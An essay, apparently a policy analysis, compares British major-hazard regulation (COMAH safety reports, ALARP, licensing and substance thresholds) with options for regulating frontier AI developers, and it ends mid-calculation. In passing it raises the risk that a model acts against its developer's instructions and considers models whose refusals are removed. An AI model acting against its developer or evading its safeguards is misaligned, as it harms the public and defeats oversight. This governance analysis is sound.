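# The COMAH safety report regime as a model for regulating frontier AI developers

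## General duties, safety reports and licences: the background

The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) govern sites in Great Britain that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Most are chemical works, but they also include fuel stores, explosives sites and some nuclear sites. The industry body CATCH (2025) counts more than 700 COMAH businesses in the UK. Operators of the most hazardous sites must write a safety report and send it to the regulator, showing that they have identified the major accidents that could happen there and have taken the measures necessary to prevent them. The regulator does not issue a licence. *Background for operators*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, explains that the regulator must examine the report, tell the operator its conclusions within a reasonable time, and prohibit operation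 if the safety measures are seriously deficient.

People who work on AI policy disagree about how governments should regulate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some want companies to need a licence to train or release such a model. Others think that a general legal duty to act safely, with penalties for breaching it, is enough, and that anything more would slow useful work for little gain. The COMAH safety report seems to lie between these positions, and British regulators have required such reports in some form since the 1980s. Whether it would work for AI depends on which companies would have to write a report, what they would have to show in it, and what the regulator could do after reading it.

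### Four ways of regulating a dangerous activity

The general duty is the lightest of the British approaches. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges every employer to protect its employees, and anyone else whom its work might harm, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act sets the goal and leaves the method to the employer. An employer subject only to this duty does not have to send the regulator a safety document before starting work. Inspectors enforce the duty by visiting workplaces, investigating accidents, serving notices and prosecuting.

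The idea behind the Act came from a committee under Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, which reported in 1972. The committee thought that Britain had so much detailed safety law that people had come to regard safety as the inspectors' business. It thought the main responsibility lay with those who create the risks and those who work with them. British regulators still start from this principle. HSE defines a dutyholder as the person or organisation that creates the risk, and the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, written for the nuclear industry, treats the same principle as the foundation of the country's safety and environmental law. HSE also argues that goal-setting law helps innovation, since a firm can adopt a new protective measure without waiting for a rule change. The drawback is that the regulator may not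 learn of a bad arrangement until an inspector visits or an accident occurs.

COMAH adds a second layer of duties. Every COMAH operator must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must write a short major accident prevention policy. Operators of upper tier sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances, must also produce a safety report. The report describes the accidents that could happen, how likely they are or what would trigger them, the equipment and procedures that guard against them, and the management system that keeps those measures working. The operator therefore has to make its case for the site's safety before an inspector has found any fault. The regulator replies to the report, but the reply does not grant permission to operate.

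Offshore oil and gas operators face a stricter version of the same idea. Their safety case resembles a COMAH safety report in purpose and much of its content, and they too must review it at least every five years. But *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* prohibit the operation of a production installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case, whereas COMAH only requires the regulator to reply. The offshore regulations apply a lighter control to work on a well, where the operator must notify the regulator in advance and may not begin if the regulator objects. So one set of regulations can apply different degrees of control to different stages of the work.

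Of these regimes, the nuclear site licence is the furthest from a general duty. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to install or operate a reactor on a site in Great Britain without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), with an exception for reactors that power ships and other transport. *Licensing nuclear installations* (ONR, 2021) says that ONR assesses the installation's safety case, the suitability of the site, and the applicant's capability, organisation and resources before granting a licence. The assessment of the applicant sets licensing apart from the other regimes, because the licence belongs to a named company, which cannot transfer it. ONR attaches conditions to the licence and may change them at any time. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, counts 36 standard conditions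 and says ONR has broad discretion over whether to grant a licence and on what terms.

ONR keeps powers over the company after granting the licence. It can set hold points, stages at which work must stop until ONR has acted, and can require its consent before the company starts an activity such as commissioning a reactor. It can also direct the company to shut down an operation, and it can revoke the licence. ONR says it rarely uses its more drastic powers, and that its routine is mostly consents, approvals and demands for documents. Most licence conditions require the company to make "adequate arrangements" for some matter, such as maintenance or emergencies, and leave it to design those arrangements. A licensing regime can therefore be as goal-setting as the 1974 Act. The four approaches differ far more in who has to be satisfied, and when, than in how closely the rules dictate the engineering.

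More than one of the four can apply to the same operator. A nuclear operator owes the general duties of the 1974 Act as well as the duties under its licence, and if it keeps enough dangerous chemicals on the site, it comes under COMAH too.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

All four regimes hold operators to nearly the same safety standard. Operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a phrase that HSE treats as equivalent to the wording of the 1974 Act. HSE also reads COMAH's "all measures necessary" as meaning ALARP for risks to people, but for risks to the environment it looks for the best available technology.

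The test of what is "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble that a further safety measure would take, and may leave the measure out only if it can show that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1m to spare five members of staff bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

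It follows that a measure may cost more than it is worth in ordinary economic terms and still be compulsory. A draft summary of HSE's position, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004) (UKOPA is an association of pipeline operators), expresses this as a ratio. An operator may reject a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

where the factor is some number above 1 that grows with the size of the risk. HSE has no simple formula for it. Two circulars to inspectors, both since withdrawn, at least give an idea of the magnitudes. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE proposed a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks already close to what it calls broadly acceptable, and of at least 10 for risks on the edge of the intolerable. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* the value of preventing one death was about £1.65m, at 2008 prices.

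Suppose, with invented figures, that a storage tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 people. A new shut-off system would halve that chance for the 20 years that the tank has left. On average the system prevents 50 × 1/20,000 × 20 = 0.05 deaths, which at £1.65m each comes to £82,500. The system costs £400,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, since the costs are almost five times the benefits. Under ALARP the answer depends on where the risk stands. If it is near the intolerable edge and the factor is 10, the operator must buy the system, and would have to buy it at any price up to £825,000. If the risk is already low and the factor is 2, the operator may decline. (The sum leaves out discounting and the damage to the plant itself.)

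Most decisions don't require this calculation, because HSE's inspectors usually compare what the operator does with relevant good practice, meaning the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after discussion with industry, unions and others. They weigh risk against sacrifice from first principles only when the situation is complex or the technology is so new that no good practice exists. In its guidance, ONR also tells its own inspectors that a risk counts even if it has never materialised, as long as the harm is reasonably foreseeable, and that the company's ability to afford a measure is irrelevant.

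Lawyers and ministers are now arguing over the gross disproportion test itself. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, points to a passage in the Supreme Court's 2011 judgment in Quantum v Baker that calls the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended that the law should require what is proportionate instead. The UK government did not go quite as far in *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), where it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. It also complained that caution had gone beyond what safety required and that safety cases had become excessively detailed compliance documents, often written by consultants. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported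 at the end of September that clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

Anyone who wants to copy British safety regulation for AI should take that complaint seriously, because it concerns the written safety argument as much as the licence. But 39 Essex Chambers point out that a safety case has to be detailed and technical enough to satisfy the regulator that the company has its risks under control.

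### From Flixborough to COMAH 2015

On 1 June 1974 a cloud of cyclohexane escaped from a chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire and exploded, killing 28 people. Parliament was already considering the bill that became the 1974 Act, and passed it that summer, but the disaster persuaded the government that such sites needed more than general duties. Two years later a runaway reaction at a plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, spread dioxin over the surrounding towns, and the authorities evacuated hundreds of residents. The European Community responded in 1982 with the first Seveso Directive. Britain implemented it through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH), which introduced the written safety report for the largest sites.

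A second directive, Seveso II, followed in 1996. According to HSE's guidance on land-use planning, a British practice dating from 1972, managing how many people come to live and work near a hazardous site, spread across Europe under the directive. Most of the rest of Seveso II reached British law as the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999 (COMAH 1999), in force from 1 April that year. Phil Scott, an HSE principal inspector who assessed some of the first reports, called the change "a quiet revolution" and identified four new features in *Charging into COMAH* (Scott, 2000). HSE now had to share the work with the environmental regulators. Operators had to pay for it, at £102 an hour for most inspectors' time. The public gained access to the reports. Finally, operators had to demonstrate as well as describe. Under CIMAH a report could list the plant, the processes and the safety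 measures, but under COMAH 1999 it also had to justify why the operator had chosen those measures and how they would be effective.

Operators found the requirement to demonstrate safety the hardest change. Scott judged that their plants were no less safe than before, but operators had never had to set out the link between each hazard and the measures against it. Charging caused the most resentment, among both operators and regulators. Inspectors feared it would harm their good relations with the companies, and the Health and Safety Commission (HSC), which then oversaw HSE, had opposed charging and left ministers to decide. Operators still pay the full cost of the time the regulator spends on them under COMAH.

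The present regulations replaced COMAH 1999 on 1 June 2015 and implemented most of the third Seveso directive, Seveso III, of 2012. They brought the list of dangerous substances into line with newer European rules on chemical classification, required some basic public information about every COMAH site, and widened the duty of neighbouring sites to share information where an accident at one could set off an accident at another. Britain has kept the regulations since leaving the European Union.

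The regulator under COMAH is called the competent authority because it is more than one body. HSE, or ONR on nuclear sites, acts jointly with the environmental regulator for the part of Great Britain where the site is located: the Environment Agency in England, Natural Resources Wales, or the Scottish Environment Protection Agency. According to HSE's *Introduction to Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH)*, the five bodies set their priorities together through a strategic management group. The partnership was awkward at first. Scott wrote that the two organisations had different structures, priorities and expertise, that their regional boundaries did not match (the Environment Agency's followed river catchments), and that their staff used different word processors. He still thought the early results were promising. Any government that wanted to examine AI developers would probably face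 a similar problem, since one agency rarely has expertise in cyberattacks, biological weapons and the models themselves.

### Is the safety report a middle path?

HSE classes the COMAH safety report as a form of permissioning, a category that also includes licences. Its *Permissioning and licensing* page lists the report next to the offshore safety case. The same page defines a permissioning regime as one in which work can start or continue only with HSE's consent, a licence from it, or its acceptance of a safety case, yet a COMAH safety report leads to none of these. The grouping goes back at least to the early 2000s, when HSC consulted on a policy for permissioning regimes that, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, covered safety cases, safety reports and licensing. Brightmine's *HSC finalises permissioning principles for major risks* records the policy's adoption.

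HSE's view has some support. The operator of a new upper tier site must wait for the competent authority's conclusions before going ahead, and an authority that must prohibit seriously deficient operations has much of the power of one that can refuse a licence. But operators hold no COMAH permission that the authority could take away, and the authority never certifies that a site is safe enough to run. Calling the regime a "middle path" is therefore an interpretation. Supporters of licensing and supporters of general duties can each find features they like in it, which may be part of its appeal in the debate about AI.

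### Why the question arises for frontier AI developers

The 1974 Act already applies to any company that employs people in Great Britain, including AI developers, and its duty to people outside the workforce is worded in a way that could reach quite far. It is much less certain that a court would extend that duty to harm a stranger does with the help of a model, which nobody had in mind when writing the Act. Those who look to COMAH for something more specific usually have three features of the industry in mind.

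Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, far fewer than the 36 nuclear sites that ONR listed as licensed in 2021 or the hundreds of businesses under COMAH, so a regulator would have time to read a long document from each. The harm could be very large and fall mostly on people with no dealings with the company: a model might help someone to build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or might itself act against its developer's instructions. Legislators added safety reports and licences to the general duty to deal with low-probability, high-consequence events of this kind.

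The companies hold most of the knowledge about these risks, because they run the training, see the test results first and decide which to publish. Robens's principle fits this well, since whoever creates the risk is also best placed to understand it. But a general duty alone depends on inspectors being able to compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice, and good practice for frontier models is new and changes quickly. A duty to demonstrate would require the developer to show the regulator its reasoning while there was still time to question it.

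The same gap in knowledge makes the demonstration harder to write. Chemical engineers have decades of records of failed valves and burst pipes, but HSE still warned its inspectors that an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. An AI developer has no comparable record for the worst outcomes, so the shut-off calculation above would have no trustworthy number to start from. In its withdrawn circular on ALARP, HSE said that where the uncertainty is large, the operator of a chemical site should put in place any measure that looks reasonable on its face. If the same rule applied to AI, the developer and the regulator would have to argue over which measures look reasonable.

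## Which operators are caught: quantity thresholds and their AI counterparts

COMAH places its duties on the operator of an "establishment". Regulation 2 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* defines an establishment as the whole location under one operator's control where a dangerous substance is present in at least a listed quantity. The operator is the person in control of the site. Duties also apply before the site exists, when the operator is the person who proposes to control it or, if nobody knows who that will be, the business that commissioned its design and construction.

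The test does not depend on the size of the company. A family firm with 25 tonnes of chlorine runs an upper tier site, while a multinational with 9 tonnes and no other dangerous substances is outside the regulations. Regulation 3 also exempts some activities and sites, including offshore oil and gas, most mining, transport by road, rail or pipeline, and sites that the Ministry of Defence controls (but not a defence contractor's own factory).

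### Two thresholds and two sets of duties

Schedule 1 lists dangerous substances, some by name and others by category, and gives most of them two quantities. A site that reaches the first is lower tier, and one that reaches the second is upper tier. The quantities are lower for more dangerous substances: 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes for petrol, 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 300 and 750 kilograms for phosgene, a poison gas.

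| Duty of the operator | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take all measures necessary, and demonstrate this to the competent authority | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the authority before construction, operation and significant changes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a major accident prevention policy, run a safety management system to carry it out, and review the policy at least every five years | Yes | Yes |
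| Send a safety report, and review it at least every five years | No | Yes |
| Wait for the authority's conclusions before building or starting up a new site | No | Yes |
| Prepare an internal emergency plan, and supply information for the external one | No | Yes |

Lower tier operators also have to demonstrate that they have taken the necessary measures, but they don't need to do so in a report that the authority examines in advance.

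The notification under regulation 6 is short. It names the operator and the person in charge, lists the substances and their quantities, describes what the site will do with them, and mentions anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. The authority therefore knows about every COMAH site, including the many that will never send it a safety report.

The regulations also treat a site that moves up a tier differently depending on the reason. An operator that would cross the upper threshold by bringing in more of a substance must send its report and wait for the conclusions before doing so. If the site crosses for another reason, such as the authorities reclassifying a substance already there, the operator has a year to notify and two years to send the report. This delay is fair to a chemical company that has changed nothing, but an AI regulator that lowered its threshold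 and allowed two years would receive reports on models that most customers had already stopped using.

### Adding substances together

Suppose that a site holds 30 tonnes of flammable gas and 250 tonnes of flammable aerosols of the more dangerous kind. The upper tier thresholds are 50 and 500 tonnes, so neither stock reaches its own. Note 4 to Schedule 1 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* then requires the operator to add up the fractions:

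30/50 + 250/500 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

A total of 1 or more makes the site upper tier, although neither substance would do so alone. The operator calculates separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, adding only substances from the same group. Gas and aerosols are both physical hazards, so they are added together in this example. If the second stock were instead 10 tonnes of a highly toxic but non-flammable liquid, with a threshold of 20 tonnes, its 0.5 would go into the health sum and the site would stay lower tier. If the gas in the original example were liquefied petroleum gas, which is listed separately with an upper threshold of 200 tonnes, the total would fall to 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65.

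In the calculation, the operator ignores any substance held at or below 2% of its threshold, provided that it is kept where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

A rule like this is attractive for AI because a developer could not escape it by building many smaller models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan question whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing power to train. Under the COMAH approach, the regulator would add up the computing power used to train all of them.

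It is less clear what the regulator should add together. Fuel in neighbouring tanks burns in the same fire, but two AI models may have nothing to do with each other, or may be dangerous only as a pair. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable autonomous agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them. Each might be tolerable alone, but COMAH would miss the combination because it adds up each type of hazard separately. The 2% rule would carry over better, since under its proviso a small model that helps to train or monitor a large one would still count.

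Any such sum needs a record of what the company is running. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work, measured in hours of chip time, in a single database. They designed this to verify a slowdown in AI development, but a regulator could use the same records to apply a threshold. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

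### Hazards that are not there yet

Under COMAH, a substance counts as present if the operator anticipates having it, or if it is reasonable to foresee that a process that goes out of control might generate a large enough quantity of it. The plant at Seveso, for example, released dioxin, which it was not built to make. A site can therefore be upper tier because of a substance its operator never intends to produce.

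The same wording would be useful for AI. A model's anticipated capabilities would be those its developer expects from the next round of training. Its foreseeable capabilities would include whatever it could do if someone stole it, removed its refusals, connected it to better tools or gave it much longer to work on a problem. A developer could not stay below the threshold by pointing to its safeguards, because the model would be assessed as if they had failed. The safeguards would still count in the safety report, where the developer would have to show that they work.

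The word "foresee" is harder to apply to AI. A chemist who knows what is in a reactor can usually work out what a runaway reaction might produce, but AI developers can make only much vaguer forecasts. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of that stage. But the measure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A regulator might instead have to make developers assume that any model they expect to be well ahead of all existing ones will have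 the next level of dangerous capability, unless they can show otherwise.

### Training compute as the equivalent of tonnage

Most proposals for AI have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Like tonnage, it is a single number that the developer knows roughly in advance. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that it appealed to regulators because they could see who was scaling up by tracking the hardware, they could predict roughly how capable the result would be, and the burden would fall on large companies that could bear it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most of the bill's supporters saw the threshold as a rough proxy for the generation of models after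 GPT-4.

The proxy soon weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which performs better the longer it thinks. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had also stayed below 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the very largest Claude models may still be above the threshold. Even so, a law with 10^26 as its only trigger would miss most of the models that a leading developer released that year.

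A fixed compute threshold can quickly become too lax as training methods improve. Suppose, with an invented figure, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After t years, a model trained with 10^26 operations is as capable as one that would have needed 3^t × 10^26 at the start. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 therefore lets through models equivalent to ones trained with up to nine times the compute legislators meant to allow. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 makes up for log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, years of progress, after which the regulator has to lower it again.

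Tonnage thresholds do not have this problem, because a tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1984. COMAH does weight some substances by toxicity. Its threshold for dioxins is one kilogram of the most toxic form, and the quantity of each related compound is multiplied by a toxicity factor as low as 0.0003 before it counts towards that threshold. Regulators could weight training compute by the efficiency of the training methods in the same way. But toxicity factors come from published science, whereas AI companies guard their training methods closely.

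Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in remarks reported by IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that a threshold of 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside the rules. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. The investor David Sacks objected to the 10^25 threshold when it appeared in a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports his view that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

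McCandlish and Sacks could both be right. Better methods bring dangerous models below a fixed line, while cheaper chips push ordinary companies above it.

Measuring compute is harder than weighing a stock of chemicals. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the company restarted. They also ask whether a small model should be covered if a large model discovered the design that lets it be trained with far less compute. Legislators could answer these questions, but a company close to the threshold would have good reason to arrange its training around the answers. Chemical companies have a similar incentive to hold 49 tonnes instead of 50, but holding less reduces the hazard. A developer that stays under a compute threshold by using a better method may end up with the same model.

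### Revenue, rank and measured capability

California responded to the complaint about start-ups by adding a revenue test to SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill gained a $100 million revenue threshold alongside the compute one to avoid burdening smaller companies. Legislators later raised the figure. Revenue is easy to check and a good indicator of which companies can afford the paperwork, but it has little to do with danger. A company could raise billions from investors, train a very capable model for its own use and sell nothing. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, was meant to cover such cases with a longer list of criteria, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, and more than 500 staff working on it.

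A trigger could also be based on companies' rank. In December 2026 California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill aimed at the five fastest-moving AI companies, as Focal News reported in *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A rank-based trigger never goes out of date, and the regulator always knows how many reports to expect. But it would leave out the sixth company even if its models were as dangerous as the fifth's, and it would still cover five companies if none were dangerous.

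Measured capability comes closest to the hazard itself. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests into one score. It gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154, with a range of uncertainty from about 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether that model was above it. A general score also does not directly measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon. The uncertainty may grow, too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

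Timing is also awkward because a chemical operator sends its notification before construction starts, whereas nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one.

COMAH partly allows for gaps in its lists. Under note 5 to Schedule 1, a substance that falls outside the official classification system but could cause a similar accident provisionally goes into the most similar category. An AI regulator with an equivalent power could regulate a model that was below the compute threshold but had the capabilities of models above it. The numerical threshold would then matter less, but developers would be less certain whether they were covered.

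### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect such a figure to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. They estimate that there are five to ten such companies in the United States.

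They also argue that many risks do not come from a model's properties. A company might fail to protect a powerful algorithm from spies, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check, and rules about models would cover none of these. A law that imposes duties on each new model also has to define what counts as new, which is hard because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing models. If the duties fall on the company, it can report on its activities at regular intervals and whenever it makes a major decision.

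COMAH already works this way once it applies. The safety report covers the whole site and how the operator manages it, so the operator does not write a new one for each delivery of chlorine. But the trigger is still the hazardous material, which makes COMAH closer to a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider, in which training a single model above a compute threshold brings all of the company's risky activities under regulation. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the weaknesses of the compute threshold.

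They consider two objections to their proposal. The first is that a company might split its spending between subsidiaries. They argue that courts and regulators have long experience of looking through such arrangements, for example with the tests of common control in banking law, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they admit that they have no very good answer to this. Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold can also become less effective over time. If better methods make training much cheaper, a small company may eventually build a dangerous model for well under $1 billion.

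Still, a company's total spending seems a better guide to who should write a safety report than the size of one training run, because it also covers research, security and internal use, where many of the risks lie. Compute would remain useful for the lighter duty of notification. McCandlish acknowledged that AI companies usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, so a regulator may not know who is approaching a threshold. A short notice before each large training run, giving the expected compute, the location and the person in charge, would be a small burden on a developer. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards that every AI company, however small, would have to follow.

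### Who is the operator, and what could Britain reach?

A chemical site has one address, but an AI company may train a model in one country and serve it from data centres in a second, while a customer in a third adapts it for its own product. Asking who is in control, as COMAH does, still helps identify the operator. While the model stays on servers that the developer owns or rents, the developer can change it, monitor its use and withdraw it, so the developer is the natural operator. The owner of the data centre is more like a landlord. In the United States, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers, while SB 1047 would also have placed some on companies that supply computing power.

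Customers are harder to classify. Under COMAH, a business that buys chlorine and stores enough of it becomes an operator, and the manufacturer's report does not cover that business. The same rule could apply to a company that holds its own copy of a model, including an openly released one, and modifies it substantially. The rule would make little sense for the thousands of businesses that adapt a model through the developer's service. They cannot inspect the model, and as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, users have little ability to detect dangerous properties that arose in training. For these customers, the developer would have to remain the operator, and its report would have to cover the modifications it allows.

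If Parliament copied COMAH's territorial reach exactly, the regulator could act only on training, storage and operation in Great Britain. At least one major developer would be within reach, since Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as a British organisation, although a company based in London can train its models elsewhere. Developers could avoid the regime by putting their data centres abroad, while people in Britain went on using the same models.

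Parliament could instead require a safety report from any company that offers a sufficiently capable model to users in Britain, wherever it trained the model. The spending test would then have to count the whole corporate group's spending worldwide, or a foreign developer with a small London office would fall below it. The regulator could forbid supply in Britain and penalise a British subsidiary, but it could not stop a training run at a data centre in Texas, or enter the site without the cooperation of the company or the American authorities. The rule also would not cover a model that a foreign company used only internally, even if an accident with it could affect Britain.

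Foreign developers would also answer to other regulators. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the same model could be covered in one state and not in another. Britain would add another definition of which models are covered. If Britain required much more than the other jurisdictions, a developer might keep its newest models out of the country, so the regulator's leverage would depend heavily on how much the company wanted British customers and staff.

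## What a safety report must demonstrate

Regulation 5 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* requires every COMAH operator to take all measures necessary against major accidents and to demonstrate to the competent authority that it has done so. These duties are separate, so an operator with excellent equipment is still in breach if nobody on the site can explain why that equipment is enough, even though the plant may well be safe.

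Lower tier operators normally demonstrate this when an inspector asks them to during a visit, according to the COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance for staff of the environmental regulators. Upper tier operators demonstrate most of it in the safety report.

### The burden of showing that a site is safe

In a criminal trial the prosecution normally has to prove its case, but section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes an exception. If a company is charged with failing to do something so far as was reasonably practicable, it has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. But this helps the regulator only once it has brought a prosecution, often after someone has been hurt.

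Regulation 5 puts a similar burden on the operator even when there has been no accident or prosecution. The authority does not have to find a fault before it asks why the site is safe. Rushton and Finch, consultants who help companies write safety arguments, describe this in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (2018) as asking operators to "get their defence in first". They point out that the 1949 judgment behind the ALARP test expects a company to weigh risk against sacrifice before an accident. A justification written afterwards may be of little use in court.

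It is less clear whether section 40 applies to regulation 5. Regulation 27 extends sections 33 to 42 of the 1974 Act, including section 40, to COMAH. However, section 40 covers only duties to do what is "practicable" or "reasonably practicable", or to use the "best practicable means", and regulation 5 uses none of these phrases. On a literal reading, the prosecution would therefore have to prove that the operator left out a necessary measure. But HSE treats "all measures necessary" as an equivalent test, so a court might decide that the wording makes no difference. Rushton and Finch assume that an operator's defence would have to satisfy section 40. A prosecutor could avoid the problem by charging the operator under the general duties of the 1974 Act, which do say "so far as is reasonably practicable".

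Rushton and Finch also think the duty to demonstrate adds less work than operators suppose. Companies have had to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable since 1974, and all but the smallest have had to record their risk assessments since 1999. On this view, COMAH only requires the operator to show the authority a process that should already exist. That seems right for a well-run company, but not every company has such a process. In one of their cases, the circulation list of a safety report included only the safety manager and the control room, and it was unclear how the directors had learned what was in it.

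### What goes into the report

Regulation 8 lists five purposes of a safety report. The first four are things to demonstrate, and the fifth only requires information. A tank of fuel whose floor might corrode gives an idea of what each could involve:

| Purpose under regulation 8 | What the operator might show for the tank |
| --- | --- |
| A major accident prevention policy and a safety management system are in effect | Who orders inspections of the tank floor, and what happens if one is late |
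| The operator has identified the hazards and accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures | How the floor could leak, where the fuel would go, and what would stop it |
| Design, construction, operation and maintenance are adequately safe and reliable | How thick the floor is, how fast it corrodes, and how well the leak detector works |
| The operator has an internal emergency plan, with enough detail for others to prepare an external one | Who shuts down the site and who alerts the local authority |
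| The authority has enough information for decisions about new developments nearby | How far a fire or explosion could reach |

Schedule 3 sets out the minimum contents of a safety report. The operator must describe the site and its surroundings, the processes, and the dangerous substances, including the largest quantity of each likely to be present and how it behaves in an accident. It must explain how it trains staff, controls changes to the plant, investigates near misses and audits itself. It must also review past accidents involving the same substances and processes, and name the specific measures it has taken to prevent similar ones. Regulation 9 also requires the report to identify the organisations that helped prepare it, so the authority can at least see when consultants were involved.

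For each accident scenario, the operator must describe the possible causes, including natural ones such as floods and external ones such as an explosion at a neighbouring site. It must also estimate how severe the accident would be and show the area it would affect. Schedule 3 requires the probability of the scenario "or the conditions under which" it might occur, so a numerical probability is not mandatory. Without one, however, an operator will find it hard to justify leaving out an expensive safety measure.

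A large site has far too many valves and pipes to analyse each one separately, so the operator groups similar hazards and writes up a representative scenario for each group. In *Joining up the dots*, Woodford-Phillips and Beedle (2019) give the example of leaking pumps at a refinery, which might need three scenarios: a petrol pump that causes a pool of burning fuel, a liquefied gas pump that causes a vapour cloud explosion, and a gas oil pump that causes pollution. They warn that the largest tank or pump isn't always the right one to choose, because a smaller one may be closer to people or have fewer safeguards.

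### Following one hazard: a leaking fuel tank

The COMAH Competent Authority works through an example, with illustrative figures, of a fuel tank on a permeable base. The tank's floor leaks, and fuel seeps into the groundwater. Some of the fuel could also travel underground to the control room and fill the building with explosive vapour. The authority cites a 2007 petrol leak at a terminal in Plymouth as evidence that this second scenario is credible.

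The next step is to estimate the likelihood. Industry data suggest that tank floors fail about four times in every 10,000 tank-years, and the authority assumes that a quarter of these leaks are large. So the tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a large leak each year and a 3 in 10,000 chance of a small one. The authority puts the chance of a control room explosion at 5 in a million each year, after allowing for the chance that the vapour ignites and how many people are usually in the building.

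For severity, the authority uses the £3m it cost to clean up a kerosene leak in 2005 and assumes £100,000 for a small leak. It values the five lives in the control room at £9m and the building at £10m.

The operator could put a liner under the tank, which the authority assumes would fail to hold a leak one time in 100. To find out how much the operator should be willing to pay for it, the authority calculates for each outcome:

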